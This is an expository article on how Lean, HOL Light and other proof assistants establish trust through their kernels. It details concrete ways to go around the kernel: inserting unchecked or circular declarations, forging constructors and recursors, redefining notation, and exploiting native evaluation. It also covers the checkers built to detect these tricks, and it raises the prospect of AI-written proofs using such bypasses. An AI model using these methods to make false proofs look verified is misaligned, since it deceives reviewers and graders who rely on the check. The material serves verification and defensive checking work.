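# Metaprogramming and host-language access in proof files as a way around the kernel

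## How a proof assistant decides that a theorem is proved

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs, written in a formal language, against the rules of a logic. Mathematicians use proof assistants for arguments that referees cannot check by hand, such as Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, and companies use them to verify cryptographic code. Four widely used ones are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. All four are large programs, and large programs contain bugs, so their designers make correctness depend on one small part, the *kernel*, which checks every inference or every finished proof. Bugs elsewhere may then waste the user's time but should never produce a false theorem.

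In most of these systems, a proof file can also contain general-purpose code that runs while the assistant processes the file. Nearly all such code searches for proofs and sends what it finds to the kernel. But code in a proof file can sometimes record a statement as proved without the kernel having checked it, or pass the kernel data that the kernel's programmers never expected. Whether a given system allows this, and whether anyone would notice, depends on how the system keeps track of what it has proved.

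### From source text to a tick in the margin

Take the theorem 2 + 2 = 4 in Lean. *Introduction to Lean*, a set of lecture notes from 2026, has a one-line proof:

`theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide`

Here `four` is the theorem's name, `2 + 2 = 4` is its statement, and Lean follows the instructions after `by` to look for a proof.

Lean first parses the line into a syntax tree. The *elaborator* then turns what the user wrote into a full formal term by supplying everything the user left out. The characters alone don't determine whether 2 is a natural number or a real number, for example, and the two cases need different proofs. *Eq.refl synthesised terms* (Pocock, 2023) is a thread on the Lean community's chat forum in which Kyle Miller answers Pocock's question about how Lean handles the near-identical 2 + 3 = 5 with an outline of the steps. The elaborator works out that the numerals are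 natural numbers and that the plus sign is natural-number addition, and it produces an expression several times longer than the one on the screen.

The word `decide` names a *tactic*, a program that builds a proof step by step. This one works on statements that a known procedure can settle with a yes or a no, and an equation between two natural numbers is such a statement. The tactic finds the procedure, runs it on 2 + 2 = 4, gets `true`, and writes down the following:

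`of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`

This is a *proof term*, a complete formal proof stored as data. Its rough meaning is that the procedure returns `true`, so the statement holds. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type, so it checks a proof by type checking, much as a compiler checks that a function declared to return an integer does return one.

The term is tiny because it leaves the arithmetic to the kernel. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, explains that `decide` normally evaluates its procedure twice, once in the elaborator and once in the kernel. Only the kernel's run counts as a check. Miller points out that Lean 4's kernel uses fast built-in arithmetic rather than unfolding the textbook definition of addition, so users also have to trust the arithmetic code. Under the textbook definition, the kernel would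 unfold 2 + 2 into the successor of 2 + 1, then into the successor of the successor of 2 + 0, and arrive at 4.

Once the kernel accepts the term, Lean enters `four` in the *environment*, the table of declarations that a Lean session treats as accepted. A *declaration* is a named definition, theorem, axiom or inductive type (such as the natural numbers, which are built up from zero and a successor operation). Later proofs cite `four` by name. When the kernel checks them, it looks up the entry instead of rechecking the proof of `four`, which keeps a library of some 283,000 theorems manageable. If an entry were bad, the kernel would still rely on it when checking later proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how, at the end of the file, Lean writes the additions to disk in an `.olean` file for other files to load.

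The user sees none of this process, only a pair of blue check marks beside the theorem in the editor. They mean that the elaborator accepted the statement and that the kernel accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The marks appear even when the proof of an earlier theorem in the chain has a gap, which Lean users mark with the placeholder `sorry`. A careful user therefore also types `#print axioms four`. This command produces an *axiom report*, a list of the axioms on which the theorem depends, where a hidden `sorry` appears as `sorryAx`. Three axioms are standard and harmless. For 2 + 2 = 4, the report is a single line stating that `four` depends on no axioms. One piece of ordinary software computes that line from the table and another displays it, after the kernel has finished its work.

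### Theorems as values of a guarded type

HOL Light and Isabelle follow an older design that arose from a shortage of computer memory. In 1972 Robin Milner wrote a proof checker at Stanford for a logic called LCF, the Logic for Computable Functions. The checker stored every proof in full, and Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the machine could address little more than one megabyte. In the successor system at Edinburgh, Milner kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps to make room for later ones.

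Because the system no longer kept proofs, it needed another way to guarantee that each stored theorem had been proved. Milner made "theorem" an abstract data type. Any program can hold, copy and pass around values of this type, but it can construct them only through a fixed set of functions. The initial values are the axioms, and the functions are the inference rules. Milner's group designed a programming language, ML, for this purpose, and its strict typing rules out every other way of producing a theorem. People still call this the LCF design, whatever logic the proof assistant uses.

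HOL Light has a very small kernel. Harrison (2023), in *HOL Light from the foundations*, puts it at 430 lines of OCaml, a descendant of ML, with ten primitive rules of inference, two principles for introducing definitions and three mathematical axioms. The kernel implements modus ponens, the step from "p implies q" and "p" to "q", as a function that takes two theorems and returns a third. OCaml is HOL Light's *host language*, the general programming language that a proof assistant runs in and exposes to its users.

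In a HOL Light session, a user who types `2 + 2 = 4` between backquotes gets back a term, which is an expression and not a theorem. *HOL Light Tutorial* (Harrison and Lee, 2025) shows that the system also accepts `2 + 2 = 5` as a term. To get a theorem, the user has to call a rule. `ARITH_RULE`, a program for simple arithmetic, takes the true equation and returns a value of type `thm`, displayed as `|- 2 + 2 = 4`. That one call makes many calls to the primitive rules. Harrison and Lee write that programs like `ARITH_RULE` "cannot just 'make' something of type thm, but must prove it".

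Their tutorial also applies the rule `ASSUME` to the false equation, which succeeds and returns `2 + 2 = 5 |- 2 + 2 = 5`. This theorem is valid but useless, since it means only that if two and two make five, then two and two make five. It also shows why theorems must be displayed correctly, because a printer that dropped everything to the left of the `|-` sign would show an apparent proof of a falsehood.

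### Proofs that a second program can check

Lean and Rocq keep the proof, and systems that do so can satisfy what logicians call the *de Bruijn criterion*, after N. G. de Bruijn. Paulson quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition, under which a proof assistant meets the criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. This is useful to a complete sceptic, who can write that program and rely on the logic and their own code without trusting anything the proof's author supplied. Lean's standard kernel is written in C++, and other people have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself.

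How far apart the two designs are is a matter of some dispute. Paulson insists that the LCF design is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, because an LCF system delivers no certificate that an outsider could examine. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, takes a more relaxed view: an LCF system does produce a complete proof, which the kernel checks as it comes into being and which then disappears, and with modest changes the system can write the proof out. (Steven Obua built such a recorder for HOL Light.)

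When proof files can contain code, the more important difference between systems is where they record that something is a theorem. HOL Light records it in the type of a value, so code must not be able to bypass the type system. Lean records it in a table, so write access to that table must be controlled. The de Bruijn criterion is about whether an outsider could check the proof with a separate program. In everyday use nobody does this, and the kernel that accepts `four` runs in the same process as the tactic that wrote the proof.

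### What each argument assumes

Written out in full, the case for believing a theorem that HOL Light or Isabelle displays runs as follows.

1. The logic is sound, including any axioms that users have added.
2. The kernel's code implements the rules of that logic correctly.
3. The host language enforces its types, so no code outside the kernel can construct or alter a value of type `thm`.
4. The compiler, operating system and hardware run the program as its authors wrote it.
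5. The printed report is truthful: what appears on the screen is the theorem that the value holds, with all its assumptions.

For Lean or Rocq the list is one longer.

1. The logic is sound, together with the axioms on which the theorem depends.
2. The kernel's code accepts only terms that the rules allow.
3. The host language enforces its types, so the kernel receives well-formed data and no other code disturbs its memory.
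4. Nothing enters the environment except through a successful check by the kernel.
5. The compiler, operating system and hardware run the program as its authors wrote it.
6. The printed report is truthful: the statement and the list of axioms on the screen match what the environment contains and what the kernel checked.

Discussions of trust usually focus on the logic and the kernel's code, with some reason, since both have had errors. Gordon relates that Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently found that early HOL's rule for defining constants was unsound. A user could make a definition that was true for some types and false for others, and derive a contradiction from it. Harrison adds that some versions of HOL failed to rename variables where the logic required it. Harrison later verified a detailed model of HOL Light's core, excluding the definition rules. The proof assumes that the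 implementation language, compiler, operating system and hardware work correctly, and Harrison says there is "no fully satisfactory answer" for a sceptic who doubts any of them.

The premises about types and about the environment are closer to descriptions of how people normally use the software than of how it works. OCaml contains functions that bypass its type checker, and a Lean metaprogram can put an unchecked entry into the environment by low-level means. The premises tend to go unstated because they sound like descriptions of the software itself.

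Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, observed that a person reads a string of characters while the checker works on a tree-shaped data structure. A reader who does not understand how one maps to the other, he argued, can believe nothing the checker reports. Pollack thought that people who discuss LCF-style systems often overlook this because they take the kernel to be the only critical part. Readers must also trust the tool that lists a proof's assumptions, because the proof is far too long for them to list the assumptions themselves. In HOL Light, users can change how terms are displayed. Harrison and Lee show beginners how to remove the routine that prints terms and how to reinstall it, each with one line typed at the prompt. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, mentions that look-alike Unicode characters could hide a changed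 definition, and treats protection against such tricks as an open problem.

Even with a perfect report, no machine can determine whether the formal statement means what the reader takes it to mean. Pollack separates "Is it a theorem?" from "What theorem is it?" and gives only the first question to the computer. A statement that rests on two hundred definitions is much easier to misunderstand than 2 + 2 = 4.

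### Why nobody has to trust a tactic

If `decide` had a bug and reported success on 2 + 2 = 5, it would write the same short proof term as before, with `true` in it. The kernel would run the decision procedure, get `false` instead of `true`, and reject the term. A faulty `ARITH_RULE` in HOL Light could not even construct the false theorem, because no sequence of calls to the primitive rules produces it. A buggy tactic can at worst fail, run forever, or prove something other than what the user wanted.

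This holds no matter how a tactic works internally. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives the example of Aesop, a Lean library that searches for proofs automatically. Its developers wanted a data structure that Lean's kernel would reject as a definition, so they marked it `unsafe`, which lets the code run but keeps it out of proofs. Aesop uses this structure in its search, and the kernel checks the resulting proofs like any others.

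The same guide gives the general rule that tactics and other metaprograms "do not need to be trusted at all". (A *metaprogram* is code in a proof file that runs while Lean processes the file and can produce terms, tactics or declarations.) The guide limits this rule to proofs that the user exports and checks elsewhere. Anyone who skips the export is also trusting the elaborator, the parser and the other parts of Lean outside the kernel.

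A metaprogram need not be trusted to produce a correct proof term, because the kernel checks the term it returns. That check doesn't protect against anything else the program does to the environment, the display or the disk while it runs. The Lean manual states that elaborators for top-level commands can perform arbitrary input and output, and warns that building a library from a determined attacker can compromise the user's whole system.

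Proof assistants have good reasons for offering a language with these powers, even though one without them would be safer. Proofs that use only primitive rules are painfully long, and nobody can foresee which shortcuts users will need. Stanford LCF had a fixed set of proof commands that users could not easily extend, and Gordon lists this and the memory problem as the two faults that Milner set out to correct. ML solved the extension problem by making tactics ordinary functions that users could write and combine. According to *Extensibility and LCF*, users may write arbitrary programs to prove a fact, and may build up terms and take theorems apart as they like, but only the primitive rules create theorems. The abstract type seemed to make the language safe, so there was no reason to withhold any of it from users.

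Later systems also give users a programmable environment. According to Paulino and colleagues in *Lean 4 Metaprogramming*, Isabelle exposes ML and Scala, and Rocq exposes OCaml. Lean's own tactics and elaborator are mostly written in Lean, so a user can define a new tactic a few lines above the theorem that needs it, in the same file and language. Some systems give users no such environment, and Harrison and Lee mention Mizar as an example.

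### Honest and malicious proofs

People who wanted their own proofs to be right developed most of this reasoning. In 2022, Paulson considered a different case, in which a contractor paid to deliver a verified operating system cuts corners and hides it, "perhaps even by tampering with the parsing and display of formulas". Paulson thought it would be paranoid to build a proof assistant to withstand such deception.

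Lean's manual now explicitly distinguishes *honest* proof attempts from *malicious* ones. An attempt is honest if its goal is to create a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, including bugs in tactics and other metaprograms, but no code that clearly serves only to bypass the system, such as the debugging option that turns off kernel checking. Malicious code goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual says this "includes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs".

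The manual gives no reason for that last clause, which is probably about what a user may assume rather than what AI models intend. An honest author has no motive to write to the environment without going through the kernel or to falsify the printed report, so a user can assume by default that neither has happened. When a model wrote the file and nobody has read it, nobody can vouch for that assumption. According to the manual, both everyday checks, the blue check marks and the axiom report, presuppose that the imported libraries have honest authors.

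An earlier edition of *The Lean Language Reference* described stronger measures as necessary only in high-risk settings, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. By November 2026, the manual recommended running `comparator` whenever a proof might be malicious. This tool builds the proof in a sandbox and rechecks it outside the sandbox. By the manual's definition, potentially malicious proofs include every AI-written proof that no person has reviewed.

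## What counts as going around the kernel

A proof file goes around the kernel, or contains a *bypass*, when the proof assistant presents a statement as proved even though the kernel either never checked a proof of it or ran its check on malformed input. A proof file can be misleading without containing a bypass.

In Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, a set of seven small test files for Lean 4.34.1, one file turns on the debugging option that skips the kernel, records a supposed proof of `False` (a statement that has no valid proof and from which everything follows), and uses it to deduce 2 + 2 = 5. The file builds without errors or warnings, and the axiom report is empty. The recorded proof of `False` is an *unchecked declaration*, one that Lean treats as accepted although the kernel never checked it.

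A bypass can also leave the environment unchanged. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, has pointed out that a short macro could turn the `theorem` command into one that does nothing. Lean would then accept the text of a theorem without recording a theorem.

Henrik Böving, a developer of `comparator`, defined "well-formed" as "built from the constructors of the safe Lean language" in the thread *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, which began with Hanson (2026). Constructors are the functions that Lean's type system allows for building each kind of data. A term that offers `true` as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 is wrong but well-formed, and the kernel's job is to reject it. Hanson's term contained a natural number that was negative in memory, which no constructor can produce.

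The definition does not mention intent, so an honest mistake can be a bypass. The statement can also be true. In Limperg's *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (2023), a discussion on the Lean forum, Eric Wieser remarked that an author could use a bypass for true results "that you can't be bothered to prove". Searching a library for proofs of `False` would miss such bypasses.

### Five other failures

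**Kernel errors.** If the kernel receives well-formed input and wrongly accepts it, the kernel is at fault and nobody has gone around it. In July 2026 it accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture because it failed to check part of an inductive type. Only a metaprogram could submit the faulty type, but it did so by the ordinary route, so this was a kernel error rather than a bypass. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, argues that the kernel must reject ill-typed declarations without relying on the elaborator. NVD's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, makes the same distinction for a flaw of this kind by listing the shortcuts that the attack does not need, including `sorry`, unsafe casts and the option that skips the kernel.

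**Declared axioms and `sorry`.** Another of Sonny's files declares 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom and derives the theorem from it. The kernel checks the derivation correctly, and a second run accepts it too. The axiom report lists the new axiom, just as it lists `sorryAx` for an unfinished proof, so anyone who runs the report can see the gap.

**Native evaluation.** The tactic `native_decide` proves the same kind of statement as `decide`, but runs the decision procedure as compiled machine code, which can be much faster than evaluation in the kernel. Users then have to trust the compiler and every annotation that tells Lean to run other code in place of a definition. Niels Voss, a Lean user, counts hundreds of such annotations in Lean.

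Lean's axiom report has always shown this, but the form changed after version 4.28. Until then, the proof term cited a general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and the kernel called the compiled code to get the answer. The report listed that axiom and `Lean.trustCompiler`, whatever the computation was. Breitner's *Heads up* (2026) announced the replacement, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) dates to 27 March. The tactic now runs the computation itself and, if the result is `true`, adds an axiom asserting that one result. In Breitner's example, the report lists `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` instead of the two general names, and clicking the new name leads to the tactic that added it. A theorem that uses several native computations can show several such axioms. A script that searches reports only for `Lean.trustCompiler` will now miss these axioms, but one that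 permits only the three standard axioms works on both old and new versions.

The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide`, where the extra code is fixed and vetted. But an author who can call it freely needs only one disagreement between a definition and its compiled version to prove something false. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in a string-slicing function. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the slice was empty, and native evaluation proved that it was not. The company used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean 4.33.1, with blue check marks. The kernel correctly checked an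 argument that relied on a false axiom, listed in the axiom report as `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, and Trail of Bits says the flaw is not a kernel soundness issue.

**Altered statements.** Lean looks up what `+` means for a given type in a list of *type-class instances*, and a file can add to that list. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example in which `+` on natural numbers means multiplication. The theorem `1 + 0 = 0` is then true, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The theorem also passes the build, a recheck of the stored proof and the axiom report. The commands that display the theorem still show `1 + 0 = 0`.

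Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, was not much worried by misleading notation. Buzzard argued that the theorem's statement is short enough to inspect, even if its proof runs to a million lines. Wieser replied that the instance that changes the meaning of `+` could be anywhere in those million lines, and that tracing the instances behind a statement often produces thousands of lines of output. An independent checker would not catch the problem, because the proof is correct. When Sonny ran a separate kernel, written in Rust, on a file that redefines `+` and another that defines "prime" to include 1, it accepted both.

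**Attacks on the machine.** Opening a Lean file in an editor runs the code in it. Voss describes a file that, perhaps under the guise of repairing the installation, installs a virus that makes Lean accept certain proofs. Such an attack can make a false theorem appear proved, but it can also wipe the disk, which is why Buzzard marks students' Lean projects in a virtual machine.

The table sets these failures against the six premises of the argument for believing a Lean theorem.

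| Failure | Premise that fails | Does the axiom report show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass: unchecked declaration | 4. Nothing enters the environment without a kernel check | No |
| Bypass: malformed input | 3. The kernel receives well-formed data | No |
| Bypass: a theorem appears accepted but no entry exists | 6. The printed report is truthful | No, though asking about the missing theorem gives an error |
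| Kernel error | 2. The kernel accepts only what the rules allow | No |
| Declared axiom or `sorry` | 1. The logic and the axioms are sound | Yes |
| Native evaluation that gives a wrong answer | 1, because the added axiom is false | Yes |
| Altered statement | 6, loosely | No |
| Attack on the machine | 5. The computer runs the program as written | The attacker can decide |

Altered statements fit premise 6 only loosely because the screen shows the same statement that the environment contains, `1 + 0 = 0`, and the reader misunderstands what `+` means. In HOL Light and Isabelle, an unchecked theorem violates the premise about the host language's types instead.

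### Is a bypass a soundness bug?

Limperg opened the 2023 discussion by showing that a short metaprogram can put a false theorem into the environment without a kernel check. One participant thanked Limperg for telling people about Lean's "soundness issues", and Patrick Massot objected to the term. Mario Carneiro, who is writing a formally verified checker for Lean, agreed with Massot. He wrote that the trick leaves the logic untouched and "is just sidestepping checking entirely". Morrison also agreed, saying that the kernel can't find the mistake in a proof that the user doesn't send to it.

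Carneiro's position rests on the view that a proof assistant is a kind of compiler, which turns readable text into low-level proofs, and that a small separate program should decide whether those proofs are correct. On this view, Lean itself checks proofs as a convenience, to give authors useful error messages. Chris Wong compared the case to the programming language Rust. A Rust program can overwrite its own memory through a special system file without using any code marked unsafe, and Rust programmers do not call that a soundness hole.

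Petur Vetle, who was thinking of ordinary users rather than adversaries, argued that people who trust Lean should be able to trust a proof that Lean reports as valid, and that compiling the file and printing the axioms should be enough to check it. Vetle used Limperg's trick to "prove" that every index lies within every array, and Lean then compiled a program that reads past the end of a three-element array. Shreyas Srinivas added that a faulty proof is harder to notice than a faulty program, because a program may crash, whereas nobody runs a proof, and a bad one stays in the library and silently supports wrong theorems.

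Both sides wanted an external checker. Morrison had released a first one the day before Vetle joined in, and Srinivas was happy with it. They disagreed about how much the everyday verdict should guarantee. Carneiro is right that soundness is a property of a logic and its implementation in the kernel, but that doesn't answer Vetle's complaint, which is about the verdict. Makarius, Isabelle's longtime lead developer, makes a point similar to Vetle's about LCF systems. Even with a formally proven kernel, a system is unreliable if users can "poke around arbitrarily" in an unsafe ML environment.

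### An honest mistake

Wieser raised the case of a derive handler, code that writes routine definitions for a new data type. A simple mistake in the handler might make it add results to the environment without sending them to the kernel. Anyone who cited those results would see check marks and a clean axiom report.

Carneiro would treat this as an ordinary library bug, to be reported and fixed. That is reasonable if such bugs are rare or easy to notice. Carneiro claimed that they are rare, saying it is "basically impossible to do this kind of thing by accident" because it takes very low-level functions that nobody uses in practice. Nobody in the discussion produced an accidental case. A reply in the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* similarly assumes that tactics may contain bugs "as long as they do not corrupt memory".

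Later evidence weakens the claim somewhat. The Lean Language Reference now recommends rechecking stored proofs, partly to catch bugs in how Lean handles the kernel's state, for instance when it processes proofs in parallel. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reported a false theorem that passed without any dishonest code. In Lean 4.9, a particular line followed by `apply?`, an everyday tactic that searches the library for a usable theorem, suppressed both the error message and the warning, so the editor showed no problems and the build succeeded. Rechecking the stored file also succeeded, probably because the theorem had never entered the environment and so was not there to recheck.

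Morrison called this a bad user interface bug but "not a soundness bug", since any later proof that cited the theorem would fail. That is correct by Carneiro's standard, but it doesn't help a user who wanted only that one theorem, and the case is a bypass under the definition used here. Rute writes that people had believed this could happen only if someone put metaprogramming code before the theorem. Carneiro's claim still seems about right for unchecked entries in the environment, but code written without any intent to deceive can cause a false report of success.

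### An adversarial author

Carneiro's side has the better remedy against an adversary. Closing the route Limperg demonstrated would leave many others open. For example, a Lean file can also redefine the command that prints the axioms. Joachim Breitner pointed out in the same discussion that a file's code could in theory replace the kernel with a tampered one, and concluded that protection inside such a system "seems simply impossible". If so, no check that runs in the same process as an untrusted file can give the guarantee Vetle wants.

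Vetle and Srinivas have the better explanation, that the attack would work because people act on the everyday verdict. Srinivas mentioned instructors who mark homework and reviewers who receive large proofs from anonymous authors. Carneiro advised treating a library that contains a deliberate exploit like malware and no longer dealing with its supplier. That works for a supplier with a name and a reputation, but much less well for an anonymous submission or an AI-written file. In 2023 Buzzard saw no motive for mathematicians to cheat, but he wondered what would happen when language models discovered the trick and started "getting gold medals on IMOs" (International Mathematical Olympiads).

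In 2025 Rute avoided the argument over the word by proposing that Lean have an official tool to compare a finished proof with a trusted statement and check its axioms. Any failure of that tool should be treated as seriously as a kernel bug, "even if it isn't technically in the kernel". The question came up again in January 2026, when Hanson did not know whether a malformed number that made the kernel give a wrong result was a soundness bug. Böving answered that everyday Lean assumes a well-intentioned user and takes shortcuts for speed, and that the checkers should handle adversarial cases.

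The developers do use the term "soundness bug" for errors in the kernel's own code, even when only an attacker could exploit them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announces a fix for a "soundness bug" that can be exploited only by a malicious metaprogram running in the kernel's process, and adds that such a program already has "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted. Less than three weeks later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) stated for most of its kernel fixes whether the flaw affected users of `comparator`. That is more useful to someone with an untrusted proof than knowing whether the flaw counts as a soundness bug.

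## Adding unchecked declarations to Lean's environment

The simplest bypass in Lean is to add a declaration to the environment without calling the kernel. The environment is ordinary data that Lean code can edit, so this requires no kernel bug or memory corruption.

### The table and its contents

In Lean's API documentation, the environment is a structure whose main field, `constants`, maps each name to a record. A theorem's record holds its name, statement and proof term. According to a comment on the field, the map contains the constants that the kernel has already type-checked. Other code has to maintain this convention, because a theorem's record has no field that shows whether the kernel has checked it.

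The environment also has *environment extensions*, which store data that the kernel doesn't need. One extension stores the theorems that `simp`, Lean's simplification tactic, may use. Lean never alters an environment in place, so a metaprogram that adds a theorem to the `simp` list makes a changed copy and installs it as the current environment. In early Lean 4, the copy could differ from the original anywhere, including in `constants`.

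Lean 3 did not let Lean code add unchecked declarations to the environment. The environment was an opaque C++ object, and Lean code could act on it only through the functions that the C++ code offered. In Lean 4 the environment became "a pure lean construction", as Mario Carneiro put it in Limperg's thread, and a program could build one with any contents. Carneiro had known this for some time but had not wanted to make a big deal of it because it was somewhat inherent to Lean 4's architecture.

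Carneiro said that Lean's environment was a regular data type that metaprograms could modify at will. He added that nobody can build an LCF-style prover in Lean, because it has no truly abstract data types. He was answering MohanadAhmed (2023), who in *Arbitrary Metaprograms* had quoted a passage from the doctoral thesis of Sebastian Ullrich, a principal developer of Lean, and asked where its argument went wrong. The passage, which Carneiro called incorrect, presents the environment as an abstract data type in the LCF style, which metaprograms can extend only through a kernel function that rejects ill-typed input.

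Wojciech Nawrocki did not think adding unchecked declarations was a problem for Lean. Unlike an LCF system, Lean keeps its proofs, so a separate program can find a bad declaration later.

### The normal route and its unchecked counterpart

When a user finishes a theorem, the elaborator packages the name, statement and proof term as a declaration and passes it to `Lean.addDecl`, which sends it to the kernel through a lower-level function, `addDeclCore`. The kernel checks that the proof term has the statement as its type, and it rejects any term that still contains gaps for the elaborator to fill. It returns a new environment that includes the declaration, or an error if the check fails.

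`addDeclCore` takes a `doCheck` setting, which is on by default. When the setting is off, the function adds the declaration without type-checking it. The kernel's interface also has a function just for unchecked additions. Its documentation warns that it "compromises soundness", because a buggy tactic could produce an invalid proof and the kernel would not catch it.

A metaprogram can also bypass all these functions and edit the table directly. Lean has an `unsafe` marker for code that can break the type system, but searching for it would not find this kind of edit. The Lean Language Reference notes that whether an API function is marked `unsafe` is unrelated to whether someone can use it dishonestly.

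### Limperg's demonstration

In early September 2023, Baliuka (2023), a newcomer to the Lean forum, asked in *Cheating detection in Lean?* how someone might cheat with a file too long to read. The example was a prize-seeker who submits millions of lines and a short second file that cites them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The possible methods Baliuka listed were extra axioms, macros, a redefined hypothesis, an altered copy of Mathlib (Lean's main mathematics library), and exploiting mistakes in Mathlib or bugs in the kernel. Eric Wieser added that an imported file could run C code that interferes with the kernel's memory, but nobody mentioned adding unchecked declarations directly to the environment.

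Limperg posted that trick on 23 September, having shown it the day before to Floris van Doorn, who was surprised by it. The demonstration defines a new command whose code copies the table of constants and inserts a record named `falso`, labelled "theorem", with the statement `False`. A theorem's record also needs a proof term, and Limperg supplied the proposition `False` itself. The kernel would have rejected this record. When Kim Morrison sent it through the kernel the next day, the result was an error because the supposed proof had the type of a proposition, where a proof of `False` was needed.

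The code then installs the edited environment, and the next lines of the file prove `False` by citing `falso`. The kernel checks this second proof and accepts it. When a proof cites a theorem, the kernel looks up the theorem's entry without rechecking its proof, and the statement stored under `falso` is the one this proof needs.

Since everything follows from `False`, any later theorem in the file has a very short proof. Files that import this one also receive the entry, and Lean does not recheck it, so a file can use it to prove a major theorem without containing any metaprogramming itself.

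Kevin Buzzard used `falso` to prove a theorem called `foo`, and Lean's axiom report showed that `foo` does not depend on any axioms. The command that produces this report starts from the theorem's record, looks up each constant mentioned there, and repeats the process for those constants until none remain. It lists only the constants labelled "axiom". From `foo` the search leads to `falso`, which is labelled "theorem", and from there only to `False`, which is an inductive type, so the list is empty. Whoever writes a record chooses its label, and `falso` would have appeared in the report if Limperg had labelled it an axiom.

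Buzzard called this "not ideal" and asked what would happen if he finished his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and someone accused him of cheating in this way.

Limperg thought academic fraud was the most realistic use of the trick. A scientist could hide the insertion in a tactic advertised as powerful automation and publish impressive proofs with it. Other people who tried the tactic might discover the fraud if it could prove anything, including false statements, but probably not if it inserted a single plausible theorem and otherwise worked normally.

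### Circular proofs

On the afternoon of Limperg's post, Wieser wrote a command that runs inside the same Lean session and compares an entry's statement with its stored proof. The command detected `falso`. Kyle Miller corrected some details, then found that he could get around the corrected version if entries in the table can refer to each other in a circle.

An unchecked entry can have the statement `False` and a proof that cites the entry itself. A checker that looks up the cited name in the finished table finds the statement `False` and accepts the proof as having the right type. To find the error, a checker has to rebuild the table from the beginning, one entry at a time, so that each proof can cite only earlier entries. Morrison tested a prototype that did this on an entry named `super_false`, which was apparently circular in this way. The kernel rejected `super_false` as an unknown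 constant because the entry did not yet exist when the kernel checked its proof.

Adam Topaz had added a check like Miller's to his automatic grader for students' Lean work. He could think of several ways for students to bypass this or any other automatic check, and began skimming their code as well.

### False constructors, recursors and quotient constants

A theorem's record at least contains a proof that someone can recheck. Other kinds of record do not.

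Declaring an inductive type adds several entries to the table. For the natural numbers, these include the type itself, the constructors zero and successor, and a *recursor*, which is a constant that expresses the type's induction principle. The kernel generates the recursor from the constructors. `False` has no proof because it is an inductive type with no constructors.

Carneiro wrote a variant of Limperg's command that inserts a constructor for `False`. A constructor has no proof term to check, and any code that looks it up accepts its stated type. The first version of Morrison's lean4checker, which sends stored declarations through the kernel again, ignored constructors and recursors, and accepted the file. A theorem that cited the false constructor would fail the recheck if it was in the same file, but could pass if it was in another file that imported the first. Within two hours after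 Henrik Böving first raised the possibility, Morrison had changed the tool to compare constructors and recursors with the ones the kernel generates.

A false recursor could do as much damage. Suppose the recursor for the natural numbers lacked the base case, so that a property would hold of every number if, whenever it held of one number, it also held of the next. A property that no number has meets this condition trivially, so the recursor could be used to prove that every number has it.

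Quotients are a third case. Lean has built-in constants for treating different objects as equal, as a clock treats 0 and 12 hours. To define a function on the quotient, a user applies `Quot.lift`, which requires a proof that the function gives the same value for objects treated as equal. If a forged entry weakened this requirement, a user could apply `Quot.lift` to the function that returns its input unchanged and derive 0 = 12. At most, the axiom report would list `Quot.sound`, one of the three standard axioms.

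Lean's environment has a flag, `quotInit`, for the quotient constants. When it is on, the type checker can assume that the kernel, not the user, added them. Carneiro pointed out that a metaprogram can declare them with the wrong types, and Morrison's revised tool still skipped the constants when Morrison described it on 26 September 2023.

Carneiro saw a deeper problem behind all three cases. The table holds the results of declarations rather than the declarations themselves, and its records for inductive types contain many fields that other code assumes to be consistent. Lean 3's output format listed changes to the environment, which a checker could follow in order. Reconstructing such a list from Lean 4's table loses a lot of information, and a checker has to confirm that every derived field matches what the kernel would have produced. *LeanParanoia*, a later verification tool, rechecks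 the stored proofs and separately checks constructors and recursors, but according to its documentation, it still "cannot guarantee complete soundness".

### Removed and replaced declarations

A program that can add entries can usually remove them too. Arthur Adjedj noted that someone could delete a core constant, which would leave most declarations referring to something that no longer exists. Topaz described a subtler version, in which a metaprogram replaces a structure with a bad one of the same name. Theorems that mention the structure still look the same, but the name now refers to a different structure.

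In *modify constant by modifying Environment*, Inoue (2025) asked whether a constant declared as 1 could be made to equal 42. Böving replied that some unsupported hacks can do this, but that the change can stop other parts of the environment from type-checking.

Changing a stored definition can also produce a contradiction. Suppose that a file defines a constant as 1 and proves that it equals 1. The kernel checks the proof, and Lean stores the theorem. A metaprogram then changes the definition to 42. When a later proof cites the old theorem, the kernel unfolds the constant to 42 and accepts the conclusion that 42 = 1. The kernel has checked both proofs, but against different definitions, and it does not recheck the first proof after the definition changes.

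### Redefined commands

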